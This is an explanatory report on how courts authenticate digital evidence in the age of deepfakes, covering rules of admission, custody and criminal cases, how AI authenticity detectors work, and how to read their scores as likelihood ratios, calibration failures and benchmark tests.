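# Human oversight of AI tools that assess the authenticity of digital evidence in courts

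## How courts authenticate digital evidence and where AI tools come in

Authentication is the step in a court case where a party shows that a photograph, recording or document is what that party says it is. A witness who took the picture or knows the voice can usually prove this. Such testimony is weaker proof than it used to be, because generative AI (software that produces images, sound and text on request) lets anyone with a computer imitate a person's voice or face for little or no money. Developers now offer authenticity tools, which are AI systems that estimate whether a digital item is genuine, altered or machine-made. How a court can use such an estimate depends on rules of evidence older than the tools, and on how the tools produce their results.

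In a British custody dispute, apparently from 2019, a mother told the court that the father was dangerous and offered a recording in which he seemed to make threats. The father's lawyer, Byron James, had experts study the recording's metadata, the information a file carries about its date, device and editing. They found that the mother had doctored the audio using widely available software and online tutorials. Custody proceedings in Britain are confidential, so the public account is the one James gave to a newspaper, which ABA Journal's *Courts and lawyers struggle with growing prevalence of deepfakes* repeated.

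The mother in this case was the proponent, the party offering the item, and the father was the opponent. Their lawyers decide whether to challenge an item and whether to pay for a forensic examiner, a human expert who analyses it and can answer questions about the analysis in court. The judge decides which evidence to admit. The fact-finder, who decides what happened, is the jury in many American trials and the judge alone in most custody cases. An authenticity tool also involves its developer, who is usually absent from the courtroom. The developer chose the examples the software learned from and often the point at which it flags an item. James worried most about judges. *Deepfakes in the Courtroom* (Livingston, 2025) quotes his warning that "it would never occur to most judges" that someone might submit deepfake material.

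Accounts differ on how the mother forged the recording. The ABA Journal classed it as a "cheapfake", a cruder kind of forgery than a deepfake, while Legal Cheek's *Byron James says his client's voice was manipulated to create fake recording* reports that James blamed voice-forging software. The difference matters because software trained only to detect AI-generated speech may not flag real speech that someone cut and rearranged by hand.

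### The threshold for admission

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires the proponent to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims, so an American jury may hear a recording that nobody has proved genuine. The proponent can use evidence such as testimony from a witness with knowledge, the item's distinctive characteristics in their circumstances, or an opinion from someone who has heard the voice before. Rule 901(b)(9) also allows evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result, and this provision most naturally fits software. State courts hear most American custody cases, and New York State Courts' *Authenticating or Identifying Evidence; In General* has the same test.

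Rule 104 divides decisions about authenticity between judge and jury. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, give an example in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025). A plaintiff offers a threatening voicemail and testifies that the voice is the defendant's. The defendant answers that somebody cloned his voice. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that the defendant left the message. If not, the judge excludes the voicemail. If a reasonable jury could decide either way, Rule 104(b) leaves the question to the jurors, who hear the voicemail and both sides' evidence and must disregard the voicemail if they conclude that it is fake.

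Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone also decides preliminary questions, such as whether an expert witness is qualified. Under Rule 403, the judge may exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Grossman and Grimm describe this balance as tilted towards admission.

In practice the threshold for authenticating evidence is low. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a hearing in *USA v. Khalilian* at which the defence called a threatening recording a possible deepfake. When the prosecution proposed having a witness who knew the defendant's voice confirm that it sounded like him, the judge replied that this was "probably enough to get it in". *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) discusses *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of a video of sexual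 abuse although police never found the device that recorded it. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video.

Grossman and Grimm object that any decent voice clone would pass the familiar-voice test, and they are surely right, because cloning software is built to produce a resemblance. The objection is weaker against the proof in *Amyda*, where a forger would have needed to know about the room and the tattoo. The risk from the low threshold therefore depends partly on how often the voice or face is the only link to the person, and partly on how many forgeries reach court. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told the ABA Journal that courts had coped with generations of forgeries, including those made with Photoshop. Grossman and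 Grimm reply that a convincing fake once took skill and time and now takes a few minutes.

Canada's test for electronic documents is close to the American one. Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence* says the test requires evidence "capable of supporting a finding" of authenticity. Civil-law countries mostly rely on professional judges to both receive and weigh evidence, so doubts about an item tend to affect how much weight it gets more than whether the court considers it.

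### Acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence

Grossman and Grimm distinguish two kinds of dispute that the term "AI evidence" covers. Evidence is acknowledged AI evidence when all parties agree that an AI system made, altered or analysed it. In *State v. Puloka*, for instance, the defence openly offered a bystander's video that its expert had sharpened with an AI editing program. The parties argued about the program, not about where the video came from. The court excluded the enhanced version, noting that the expert did not know how the program's makers had trained it or whether anyone had tested it for reliability.

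Grossman and Grimm define evidence as unacknowledged AI evidence when one party says it is genuine and the other says AI made all or part of it. The name is slightly unfortunate because it seems to assume that AI was involved. *Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) instead defines the category as material that AI did generate or manipulate. Under Grossman and Grimm's definition, an authentic recording belongs to the category as soon as the opposing party calls it a deepfake. Their definition is more useful for a court that does not yet know whether the evidence is genuine.

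For acknowledged evidence, Grossman and Grimm want judges to ask about validity (whether the system measures what its makers intend), reliability (whether it does so consistently in similar circumstances) and bias. For unacknowledged evidence, the question is authenticity. The National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that supports state judges, has issued a separate list of suggested questions for each kind, according to its *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*.

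An authenticity tool brings both disputes into one hearing. Suppose the father in the custody case runs the recording through a tool and offers the result, "synthetic, 0.87". The recording is unacknowledged AI evidence, while the result is acknowledged AI evidence because everyone agrees that a machine produced it. The result fits what Grossman and Grimm describe as an expert's disclosed use of an AI tool. The court then has to examine the tool before using its result to assess the recording. The burden is also uneven, because the mother can get her recording admitted with one witness who knows the father's voice, while the father may have to satisfy the stricter standards for expert evidence in Rule 702, or in the proposed Rule 707 if he offers the machine's result without an expert.

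### What the tools do

Many detectors are classifiers trained on examples. A developer collects a large set of authentic and synthetic items and labels each one. The software turns every item into numbers (the brightness of pixels, or the strength of each sound frequency from moment to moment) and passes them through a neural network, a long chain of adjustable calculations. Training gradually changes the calculations until the output is high for most synthetic examples and low for most authentic ones. The trained network then applies the same calculations to a new item to produce a score.

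Such a classifier has learned the traces left by the generators in its training set, and a different generator may leave different traces. Grossman and Grimm cite figures from 2024 in which OpenAI's image detector flagged 98% of the pictures from OpenAI's own generator but only 5% to 10% of those from competitors' generators. Both kinds of software have changed since, so these figures are out of date, but the same problem can arise whenever a new generator appears. The score can also be hard to interpret. According to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence*, digital investigator Joseph Pochron told a conference that every verification tool on the market was a black box in how it calculated the percentage of an item that was AI-generated. A lawyer who sees a score of "70%" may not know whether 70% of the recording is artificial or there is a 70% chance that the recording is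 artificial.

Some users skip the specialised detector and ask a general multimodal model, a chatbot that accepts pictures or sound as well as text, whether an item is real. The model converts the item and the question into numbers and generates an answer piece by piece, each piece a probable continuation of what came before. The answer usually includes fluent reasons and sometimes a percentage. This procedure does not tie the percentage to a record of right and wrong answers, and rewording the question can change the answer. Until somebody tests the model's calibration (how well its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right), users have no basis for treating "90% likely fake" as a measured probability.

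File and metadata analysis exposed the recording in the custody case. The examiner, or a program, extracts the time stamps, location, device model and traces of editing software from the file and compares them with each other and with the proponent's account. An audio file that supposedly came straight from a phone should not contain the signature of an editing suite. The method depends on having the original file, because messaging services and repeated copying often strip this information out. Pochron complained of cases in which only a re-forwarded email remained. Forgers can also write false metadata, so examiners inspect the content as well. Hany Farid, a forensic specialist at Berkeley, checks, for example, whether light and shadow are consistent across a picture.

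The last method is to look for a provenance record, which describes where a file came from and what was done to it, and may be attached to the file or kept separately. To make a signed record, the camera or app computes a short digital fingerprint of the image at capture and stores it in a form that outsiders cannot easily change. A checker later recomputes the fingerprint from the file in court. If the two match, the file is very probably the one the device captured. If they differ, a person or program has changed the file, perhaps only by compressing it. Truepic, a company that Farid advised for pay, offers a system of this kind, and an industry standard called C2PA aims to make such records common. Most evidence has no provenance record, and lacking one is not a sign of forgery. Watermarks, which are hidden or visible marks that identify a source, are even less reliable because people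 can remove them from synthetic items and add them to genuine ones.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn a score into a label, someone must choose a threshold above which the tool labels an item synthetic. The false alarm rate is the share of authentic items that the tool wrongly labels synthetic, and the miss rate is the share of synthetic items that it wrongly labels authentic. The table shows an invented test on 200 authentic and 200 synthetic recordings, with two thresholds applied to the same scores.

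| Threshold | Authentic, labelled authentic | Authentic, labelled synthetic | Synthetic, labelled synthetic | Synthetic, labelled authentic | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 170 | 30 | 20/200 = 10% | 30/200 = 15% |
| 0.8 | 194 | 6 | 136 | 64 | 6/200 = 3% | 64/200 = 32% |

Raising the threshold means the software mislabels 14 fewer authentic recordings as synthetic but misses 34 more fakes. The software is the same in both rows, so the choice between them depends on which mistake the court would rather risk, not on a technical fact. A single accuracy figure (87.5% in the first row, 82.5% in the second) does not show this trade-off. The counts also give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the item is synthetic than if it is authentic. For a "synthetic" label in the first row, the ratio is 85% divided by 10%,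 or 8.5.

Grossman and Grimm complain that developers often keep their tools' error rates to themselves. An average rate can also hide a group for whom the tool does much worse. When outsiders tested several detectors of AI-written text, they found high false alarm rates, especially for writing by people whose first language was not English. A court would want to know whether a tool has similar problems with accented speech or recordings from cheap phones.

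### Crediting a fake, discrediting a genuine item

Courts can make the same two mistakes without any software. According to an article in the National Law Review, they can believe fabricated evidence or give in to a baseless challenge to genuine evidence. Grossman and Grimm give an example of each from outside the courtroom. In Maryland, a school principal lost his post and received death threats over a racist recording in his voice, which forensic experts later found to be partly AI-generated. In Pennsylvania, police arrested a mother for allegedly making deepfake pictures of her daughter's cheerleading rivals drinking and vaping. The pictures were real, though a court did convict her of harassment for messages she had sent.

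Once jurors have seen a fake video, its effect on them may be hard to undo. Grossman and Grimm describe a 2010 experiment at the University of Warwick in which students took part in a gambling task and were later told that a fellow participant had cheated, though nobody had. Nearly half of those who watched a doctored video of the cheating were willing to testify that they had seen it happen, compared with one in ten of those who were only told about it. The experiment tested the memories of students who had been present, so it is indirect evidence about jurors, who were never at the scene, but it gives some reason to doubt that an instruction to disregard a recording will work.

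Courts can also mistake genuine evidence for fake. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way the existence of fakes helps dishonest people deny genuine evidence more plausibly. Tesla's lawyers tried a similar tactic in a suit over a fatal crash, when they suggested that a video of Elon Musk speaking at a public conference might be a deepfake. The judge rejected the argument and ordered Musk to testify at a deposition. In 2025 Grossman predicted to Runyon that courts would encounter the liar's dividend before they encountered actual deepfakes. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the council has since advised judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but not to dismiss it out of hand either.

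Authenticity tools could make the liar's dividend smaller or larger. The defence in *Amyda* failed because the lawyer had no grounds for doubting this particular video, and a false alarm from a tool would have given him some. If a tool has a 10% false alarm rate, a party who runs ten authentic recordings through it can expect about one false alarm, and a party with several tools to choose from can keep trying. In a custody case, a missed fake may separate a father from his children, and a false alarm on a genuine recording of violence may send a child back to the violent parent.

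### Four uses of a tool

The harm an error does depends on who receives the result and what that person does next. A clerk or judge might use a tool to pick out items that deserve a closer look. Some courts need this help. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case that Mondaq describes, the court found that AI had generated at least two exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to analyse the other suspect ones. A Canadian team that Grossman co-directs is building a free tool for litigants, clerks and judges, according to *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (Wilbur, 2026). If a flag leads only to an order for the original file, a false alarm only causes a delay. If the judge trusts the item less without saying so, the parties may never learn that there was a result to contest.

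When preparing a case, lawyers can use a tool to check the other side's evidence and what their own clients bring them. A result at this stage is a reason to ask for the original device or hire an examiner, and the lawyer can drop the point if those steps find nothing wrong. Some of the best warning signs can be spotted without software. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Deepfakes, falsified evidence and family law* warns family lawyers about dramatic items that the other side files at the last minute and convoluted stories about why the original is missing.

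A forensic examiner can weigh an AI tool's score alongside the metadata and the physical details of the scene, and can explain in court why the software might have gone wrong. But examiners are scarce, and families in low-value or custody cases often cannot pay for one. *AI evidence in jury trials* (Runyon, 2025) also reports Grossman's view that even human experts can give only probability assessments of authenticity.

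The most demanding use is to present the result to the fact-finder as evidence. The fact-finder must then weigh the score against the testimony of people who were present, and the opponent needs a real chance to challenge the training data, the threshold and the error rates. Jawwaad Johnson of the National Center for State Courts told the same panel that people often treat AI output as fact. He offered no measurement of this and was speaking of jurors, whereas in a custody case the score usually goes to a judge.

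## What a detection score can tell a court

A judge who reads "86% fake" in a report on a recording is likely to conclude that there is an 86% chance the recording is fake. Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026) use a score of this kind as their example in *86% fake*, and object that a tool may produce it without anyone considering whether compression or unusual lighting was the cause. A more basic problem would remain even with better software. The chance that a recording is fake, meaning synthetic, depends partly on how likely a fake was before anyone ran the tool, and the tool cannot work that out from the file.

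### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds that a recording is synthetic are the probability that it is synthetic divided by the probability that it is authentic. A probability of 1 in 100 is therefore odds of 1 to 99, and an even chance is odds of 1. The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

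The prior odds (before the result) reflect what the fact-finder knows about the recording apart from the tool's output. Someone who knows only that the recording was submitted to the tool would start from the base rate. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is for synthetic and for authentic recordings, as in the earlier invented test. The posterior odds (after the result) are what the judge wants to know. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability.

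A hypothetical tool flags 90% of synthetic recordings and 2% of authentic ones, so a flag is 45 times as likely for a synthetic recording as for an authentic one (a likelihood ratio of 45). If 1 recording in 100 is synthetic, then out of 10,000 recordings the tool flags 90 of the 100 synthetic ones and 198 of the 9,900 authentic ones. A flagged recording therefore has a 31% probability of being synthetic (90 out of 288). If half of all recordings are synthetic, that probability is 98%.

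When fakes are rare, a small change in the false alarm rate can greatly change the probability that a flagged item is fake. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) uses the same base rate and catch rate with a false alarm rate of 1%, which raises that probability from 31% to 48%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which concerns AI-written text, considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. The probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is then 16% if 1% of all the essays are AI-written, and 95% if half are. The paper also suggests that most readers will take a label like "98% AI-generated" for a probability of this kind, which is a plausible guess but not a measurement.

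Nobody can use a benchmark to find the base rate of fakes among disputed custody recordings, because developers choose the mix of items in a test set for their own reasons. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, is 79% fake by design, so a program that called every picture fake would be right 79% of the time. In litigation, the share of fakes depends on who sends items to the tool and how they choose them. If lawyers send only recordings they already doubt, fakes will be more common than if they check every file in the case.

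Now suppose someone makes the recording with a new generator, and the hypothetical tool's catch rate falls to 6% while its false alarm rate stays at 2%. The table gives the probability that a recording is synthetic after each result.

| Catch rate | Result | Likelihood ratio | If 1 in 100 is synthetic | If 1 in 2 is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Flag | 45 | 31% | 98% |
| 90% | No flag | 0.10 | 0.1% | 9% |
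| 6% | Flag | 3 | 3% | 75% |
| 6% | No flag | 0.96 | 1% | 49% |

The tool is now only three times as likely to flag a fake as to flag an authentic item, and the absence of a flag lowers an even chance that the item is fake only to 49%. The judge's report would look the same as in the earlier case, because the tool applies the same threshold and prints the same label.

Detectors can miss most images from a generator released after they were trained. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran three freely available detectors on 2,000 pictures from a newer OpenAI image generator. One detector caught 7.5% of them and wrongly flagged only 1 of 2,000 authentic photographs. A flag from that detector was therefore strong evidence that a picture was AI-generated, but the lack of a flag was almost no evidence that it was authentic.

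*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* goes further, stating that failing to find signs of manipulation is not evidence that an item is authentic. This is too strong as a general rule. In the second row of the table, the absence of a flag lowers the probability of a fake from 50% to 9%, which is considerable evidence of authenticity. The warning holds when nobody knows how often the detector catches fakes from the generator that might have made the item, as is usually the case in a real dispute. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that misses by the best detectors may do the most damage, since people trust those detectors most.

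### How calibration turns a score into a likelihood ratio

A percentage can be well calibrated and still mislead a court. Even if 86% of the items that a tool scores at 86% are synthetic, that figure depends partly on how many of the items used for calibration were synthetic. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested detectors of manipulated faces on images of which 83% were fake. Suppose a tool calibrated on that mixture returns 86%. The odds of a fake were already 4.9 to 1 before the tool ran, and a score of 86% means odds of 6.1 to 1, so the result multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. A judge who started at a 50% chance of a fake should move to about 56%, and one who started at 1% should move to about 1.3%.

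To remove the base rate, the developer or examiner converts the score into a likelihood ratio, using scores from two groups of items of known origin, one synthetic and one authentic. The ratio for a given score is how common that score is in the synthetic group divided by how common it is in the authentic group. Each score has its own ratio, whereas a flag gives the same weight to an item just over the threshold and an item at the top of the scale. According to *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), researchers have published numerical methods of calculating likelihood ratios for speakers, faces, fingerprints, handwriting and glass fragments, among others. Some methods model the measurements directly, and others first reduce them to a score. The second approach is easier for detectors because they already produce a score.

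Most of this work uses the logarithm of the ratio. A log-likelihood ratio of 0 is neutral, a positive value supports "synthetic" and a negative one supports "authentic". Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, got their best results by treating the two groups of scores as bell curves of equal width. If A is the average score of authentic speech, S the average score of synthetic speech and W the width (standard deviation) of the curves, the conversion is:

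log-likelihood ratio = (S − A)/W² × (score − midpoint of S and A)

With invented values of A = 0, S = 2 and W = 1, a score of 1 falls at the midpoint and gives a log likelihood ratio of 0, which is neutral. A score of 2 gives a log likelihood ratio of 2, or a likelihood ratio of about 7, and a score of 3 gives a likelihood ratio of about 55.

Negroni and colleagues applied this to a detector made of five small networks, each designed to detect one trace that speech synthesis can leave, such as an over-smoothed sound or an unnatural drop in energy. They trained the networks on real speech to which they had artificially added the trace, so that a network could not learn some unrelated difference between real and fake recordings. They then converted each network's score to a log-likelihood ratio and added up the five ratios, so an examiner can see which traces raised or lowered the total.

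The conversion worked with only one of the four calibration sets tested. The measure used to judge it penalises ratios that strongly favour the wrong conclusion. Lower scores are better, and a system that always reported a ratio of 1, which gives the court no information, would score 1. Fakes made by adding artificial traces, samples from a 2015 benchmark, and 2019 samples chosen separately for each network all gave scores above 1. Pooling the 2019 samples and using them for every network brought the best score down to 0.638. The choice of samples mattered much more than the number, and with the successful set 50 of each kind were enough.

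Even this version was a weak detector. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, both were about 20%, so a flag would be only about four times as likely for a fake as for a genuine item. Negroni and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that ordinary detectors perform far better, so its value for a court lies in its method.

### Why the conversion fails outside the test

A conversion learned from one collection of recordings can be wrong for another. Negroni and colleagues kept their 2019 calibration and applied it to newer collections. For synthetic speech in the 2019 benchmark, the five averages they report add up to 0.94, which correctly indicates a fake. In ASVspoof 5, a newer benchmark of controlled recordings, the total was 0.00, which is neutral. In SpoofCeleb, which contains speech recorded in everyday conditions, it was −0.43, so the average fake produced evidence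 that it was authentic. Authentic speech in SpoofCeleb scored lower still, at −1.20, so the system could still rank fakes above real recordings to some extent, but its scores no longer had the same meaning. One network even detected more over-smoothing in SpoofCeleb's real speech (0.31) than in its fakes (0.24).

A large ratio can also come from an accidental feature of the test data. To demonstrate this, the team added a sixth network that measured only the length of silences. It lowered the equal error rate from about 20% to about 12% and gave log-likelihood ratios above 2 for two generators. But differences in silence are a known quirk of that benchmark, and a genuine recording might well have unusual silences because a parent trimmed the start and end before sending it to a lawyer.

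Biswas measured how badly calibration can fail on new generators. He fitted one conversion from scores to probabilities on six face-swapping programs that his main detector handled fairly well, then applied it unchanged to images from 21 generators. The probabilities were less accurate for generators whose fakes the detector struggled to tell from real faces. He measured the detector's ability to do this as the chance that it scored a random fake above a random real image. The stated probabilities missed the true frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points where this chance was above 85%, and by 45 points where it was below 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The detectors are older models, and the study is a single-author preprint that corrects a serious error in its earlier version. Still, the pattern fits what Negroni and colleagues found with audio.

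About 100 labelled images from the new generator were enough to repair the detector's calibration. A court can seldom do this, because it would need to know which generator to collect images from, and the dispute is over whether one was used at all. The repair also adds no information. A detector that cannot distinguish fakes from real images becomes well calibrated by returning 83% for every image in a set that is 83% fake, but every result then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Biswas also found that the detector's average uncertainty over a batch of images, which can be measured without labels, identified the generators on which calibration had failed. That could help a platform that receives thousands of images from one source, but a judge usually has one recording.

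A detector's score depends on the condition of the file as well as on the generator. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that the same detector may give different scores to different copies of one image, and proposes a conversion that takes image quality into account. For sound, the developers of one detector state in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) that it catches about 40 percentage points fewer fakes when they have been re-recorded from a loudspeaker, as when someone holds one phone up to another. If the hypothetical tool's detection rate fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%, a flag would still be 25 times as likely on a fake as on a genuine recording, but the absence of a flag would lower an even chance that the recording is fake only to 34%, instead of 9%. The same developers warn that their detector usually misses a single replaced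 word in genuine speech, and one word can be enough to create a threat.

### What the examiner reports and what the court decides

Forensic scientists faced the problem of prior odds long before deepfakes, in cases about glass, fibres and DNA. Their solution was for the examiner to report how strongly the findings support one account over another, and for the court to supply the prior odds, hear the other evidence and apply the standard of proof. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces the statistical basis for this division of work to a 1977 contribution by Dennis Lindley. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute has used this approach in all its laboratories since 2010.

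The argument for the division is that an examiner can test how often a tool flags authentic recordings, but usually has not heard the mother's testimony or read the father's messages, and has no authority to decide whom to believe. For criminal cases in England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) says that the judgement about which account is more likely depends on all the evidence and belongs to the fact-finder. It warns against the transposed conditional, also called the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of the evidence given a claim as the probability of the claim given the evidence. In the worked example, the fallacy would be to reason that because the tool flags only 2% of authentic recordings, a flagged recording has only a 2% chance of being authentic. With a base rate of 1 in 100, the chance is actually 69%. The regulator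 recommends that experts include an explicit disclaimer on this point in their reports.

Under a formula from Negroni and colleagues, a court should treat an item as synthetic when the likelihood ratio times the prior odds exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, the product must exceed 1, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 45 is enough if the prior probability was above about 2%. If the court wants to be 95% sure, the same flag is enough only if the prior probability was about 30% or more. The examiner's report is identical in both cases. The formula simplifies the law somewhat, since a standard of proof usually applies to the facts in dispute and not to each exhibit, but it shows why a developer's threshold cannot replace a legal one.

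The likelihood ratio also depends on which two accounts the examiner compares. *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), a guide for lawyers, explains that the accounts come from the parties or from discussion with whoever commissioned the examination, and that the examiner should review the conclusion if the accounts change. Without clear alternatives, the examiner should report only technical observations. In the custody case, a speech detector's ratio for "software cloned the father's voice" against "the father spoke these words" would not apply to a claim that the mother had rearranged his real words.

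### Objections to reporting a ratio

There is no agreed reference population of recordings for calculating the two percentages in the ratio. The authentic group might be studio speech, phone calls, or phone calls that a messaging service has compressed, and each could give a different false alarm rate. The synthetic group is harder to define, because it should contain recordings from the generators that this particular person might have used, in the right proportions. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* acknowledges that methods for estimating a likelihood ratio are controversial even in established fields.

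*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends that examiners who compare voices define a relevant population, validate the method in conditions close to those of the case, and use a verbal scale where the data do not support a number. Validating an authenticity tool this way would mean testing it on recordings from similar phones and the same messaging service. It is much less clear what an examiner should do about newly released generators. Reporting separate ratios for several plausible generators would at least show the court how far the conclusion depends on which one is assumed. Sometimes the examiner should report that no defensible ratio exists.

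A related complaint is that ratios look more exact than they are. If the 2% false alarm rate came from 4 errors on 200 authentic recordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The ratio of 45 could then be anything from 18 to about 160, and that range doesn't account for differences between the test recordings and the one in the case. A test with no false alarms can mislead more. In one of Ali's tests, a commercial detector caught 84% of 200 AI-generated images and flagged none of 200 authentic ones, which gives an infinite ratio. But Ali calculates that the result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1.83%, which would give a ratio of 46.

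One suggestion is to report a range and explain its basis. Champod and colleagues allow examiners to rely on experience where data are lacking, but insist that they say so and do not present a personal estimate as published statistics. Words alone would not help much, since "consistent with" could describe a ratio of 2 or of 2,000. Another suggestion is to show the components of the score, as *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) does for speech by reporting several separate measurements beside one calibrated result. The method's equal error rate was 8.43%, against 6.71% for a stronger conventional detector on the same recordings, and nobody tested whether a human reviewer could use the extra detail.

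The third objection is that judges and jurors do not think in odds. Most surely don't, and it would take experiments to find out how well people understand likelihood ratios. Neither Negroni and colleagues nor Biswas tested judges or lawyers. Defenders can reply that the framework mainly restricts what the expert claims, and that a judge can use it without multiplying anything. A judge who hears "this result is about 45 times more likely if the recording is synthetic, and whether it is synthetic depends on the other evidence too" has at least received a correct statement. A judge who doubts that the test recordings resembled the one in the case does not have to accept the 45 and can give the result less weight.

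In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci asks whether probabilistic reporting infringes the presumption of innocence. Prior odds are a particular difficulty, because it is hard to say what number the presumption would correspond to. Leaving the prior odds to the court keeps the expert from choosing them, but does not tell the court what to choose. A bare "86% fake" is worse in this respect, because it may include prior odds that nobody in the courtroom chose or knows about.

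### Combining the result with other evidence

In principle, the court can repeat the calculation for each piece of evidence, using the odds after one as the odds before the next. Suppose the odds of a fake in the custody case start at 1 to 1, and the tool's flag raises them to 45 to 1. An examiner then finds a log on the mother's phone showing that the phone's recorder created the file on the evening in question. If such a log is 100 times more likely when a recording is authentic than when it is synthetic, the odds of a fake fall to 45 to 100, a probability of 31%. These figures are invented, but they show how a good device record can outweigh a flag.

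Some evidence is weaker by this test than it looks. A relative's testimony that the voice sounds like the father's has a ratio close to 1 if the alternative is a competent clone, which would also sound like him. A forger would also claim, as the mother does, to have made the recording, although questioning may reveal details that a forger could not easily supply.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the recording is authentic or forged. For an authentic recording, this means a false alarm from one source must not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Metadata and a detector can fail this condition. Suppose the mother used a noise-reduction app to make quiet speech audible. The app may leave its name in the metadata and also smooth the sound enough to set off the detector. The father's lawyer would then seem to have two separate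 signs of forgery, even though both came from the same innocent edit.

Independence also determines whether a second tool adds anything. If two tools of the hypothetical kind are independent, two flags multiply the odds by 45 × 45, or 2,025, and raise the probability from a base rate of 1 in 100 to 95%. If the second tool is the first one under another brand name, two flags still multiply the odds by only 45, and the probability stays at 31%.

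Ali's experiment falls between these extremes. He compared the 2,000 AI-generated pictures with 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, and varied how many of the three detectors had to agree.

| Rule | Share of AI pictures caught | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one detector | 95.7% | 20.7% | about 5 |
| At least two detectors | 69.5% | 1.7% | about 42 |
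| All three detectors | 6.5% | 0% (none in 2,000) | too few errors to estimate |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed most of the false alarms but missed about 30% of the AI pictures. The detectors' errors were not independent. If they had been, the separate false alarm rates imply that at least two detectors would have flagged the same authentic photograph about 19 times, but this happened 33 times. Nearly all the agreement was between the two detectors that flagged pictures more often. Their separate ratios of about 5 and 14 would multiply to 73, but the ratio when both flagged a picture was about 42. That is still much stronger evidence than a flag from either alone, but a court that multiplied the two ratios would overstate the evidence by more than two-thirds. The photographs were at least 12 years old, so the false alarm rates might be different for pictures from current phones.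 Ali leaves open whether one detector with a stricter threshold would have done as well.

Other detectors behave differently, so independence has to be checked for each pair. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that two text detectors' false alarms were almost independent. Both flagged 5,278 human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Adding detectors can also increase false alarms. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a system that merged several image detectors had a false alarm rate over nine times that of a single detector. At a base rate of 1%, 13% of the merged system's alerts would be right, compared with 57% for the single detector.

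Ali compares his approach to Scots law, quoting a 2018 textbook that says crucial facts in criminal cases need evidence from a second independent source. The comparison is useful mainly because it stresses independence. A second witness who only heard the story from the first adds little, and detectors trained on the same pictures have a similar problem. Ali expects this problem to grow because larger models may increasingly share training data. He does not examine whether a Scottish court would accept two programs' outputs as two sources, and the rule he quotes would not cover a custody dispute. For the custody recording, a detector's flag and a log from the phone would be closer to two independent sources than two detectors would, provided that the examiner interpreted the log without knowing about the flag.

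## Testing detection tools on court-like material

A benchmark is a collection of items whose origin the testers already know. They run a tool on every item, compare its answers with the known origins and count the errors. Catch rates and false alarm rates like those in the earlier calculations come from such tests, and they apply to a disputed exhibit only to the extent that the test items resemble it.

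A court needs a test on the kind of item in dispute, because a tool that does well on portraits may do badly on receipts. Some of the fakes should come from generators whose output the tool's developer did not use in training, since a forger can pick any generator. The test should also include copies in the condition in which exhibits reach a court. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) groups real and AI-generated documents by condition, separating photographs of a screen, cropped views and scans. The testers should report errors separately for each generator, type of item and condition.

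Forgers may also try to defeat the tool. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) presents a joint collection of over 50,000 items from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS. It lists some of the methods forgers use, such as lowering the resolution of a picture, adding noise to a recording, or inserting a few generated frames into real footage. A test without such items measures only how well the tool detects forgeries that no one tried to disguise.

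### The CIFAR corpora

Researchers at several Canadian universities have started to build benchmarks for courts. In June 2026 Kelly McConvey, Maura Grossman and colleagues released the CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus. It consists of documents such as receipts and administrative records, according to PulseAugur's *New datasets tackle AI-generated evidence in legal settings*. The alterations range from a single edited field to an entirely fabricated document, and the training and test items come from separate sources.

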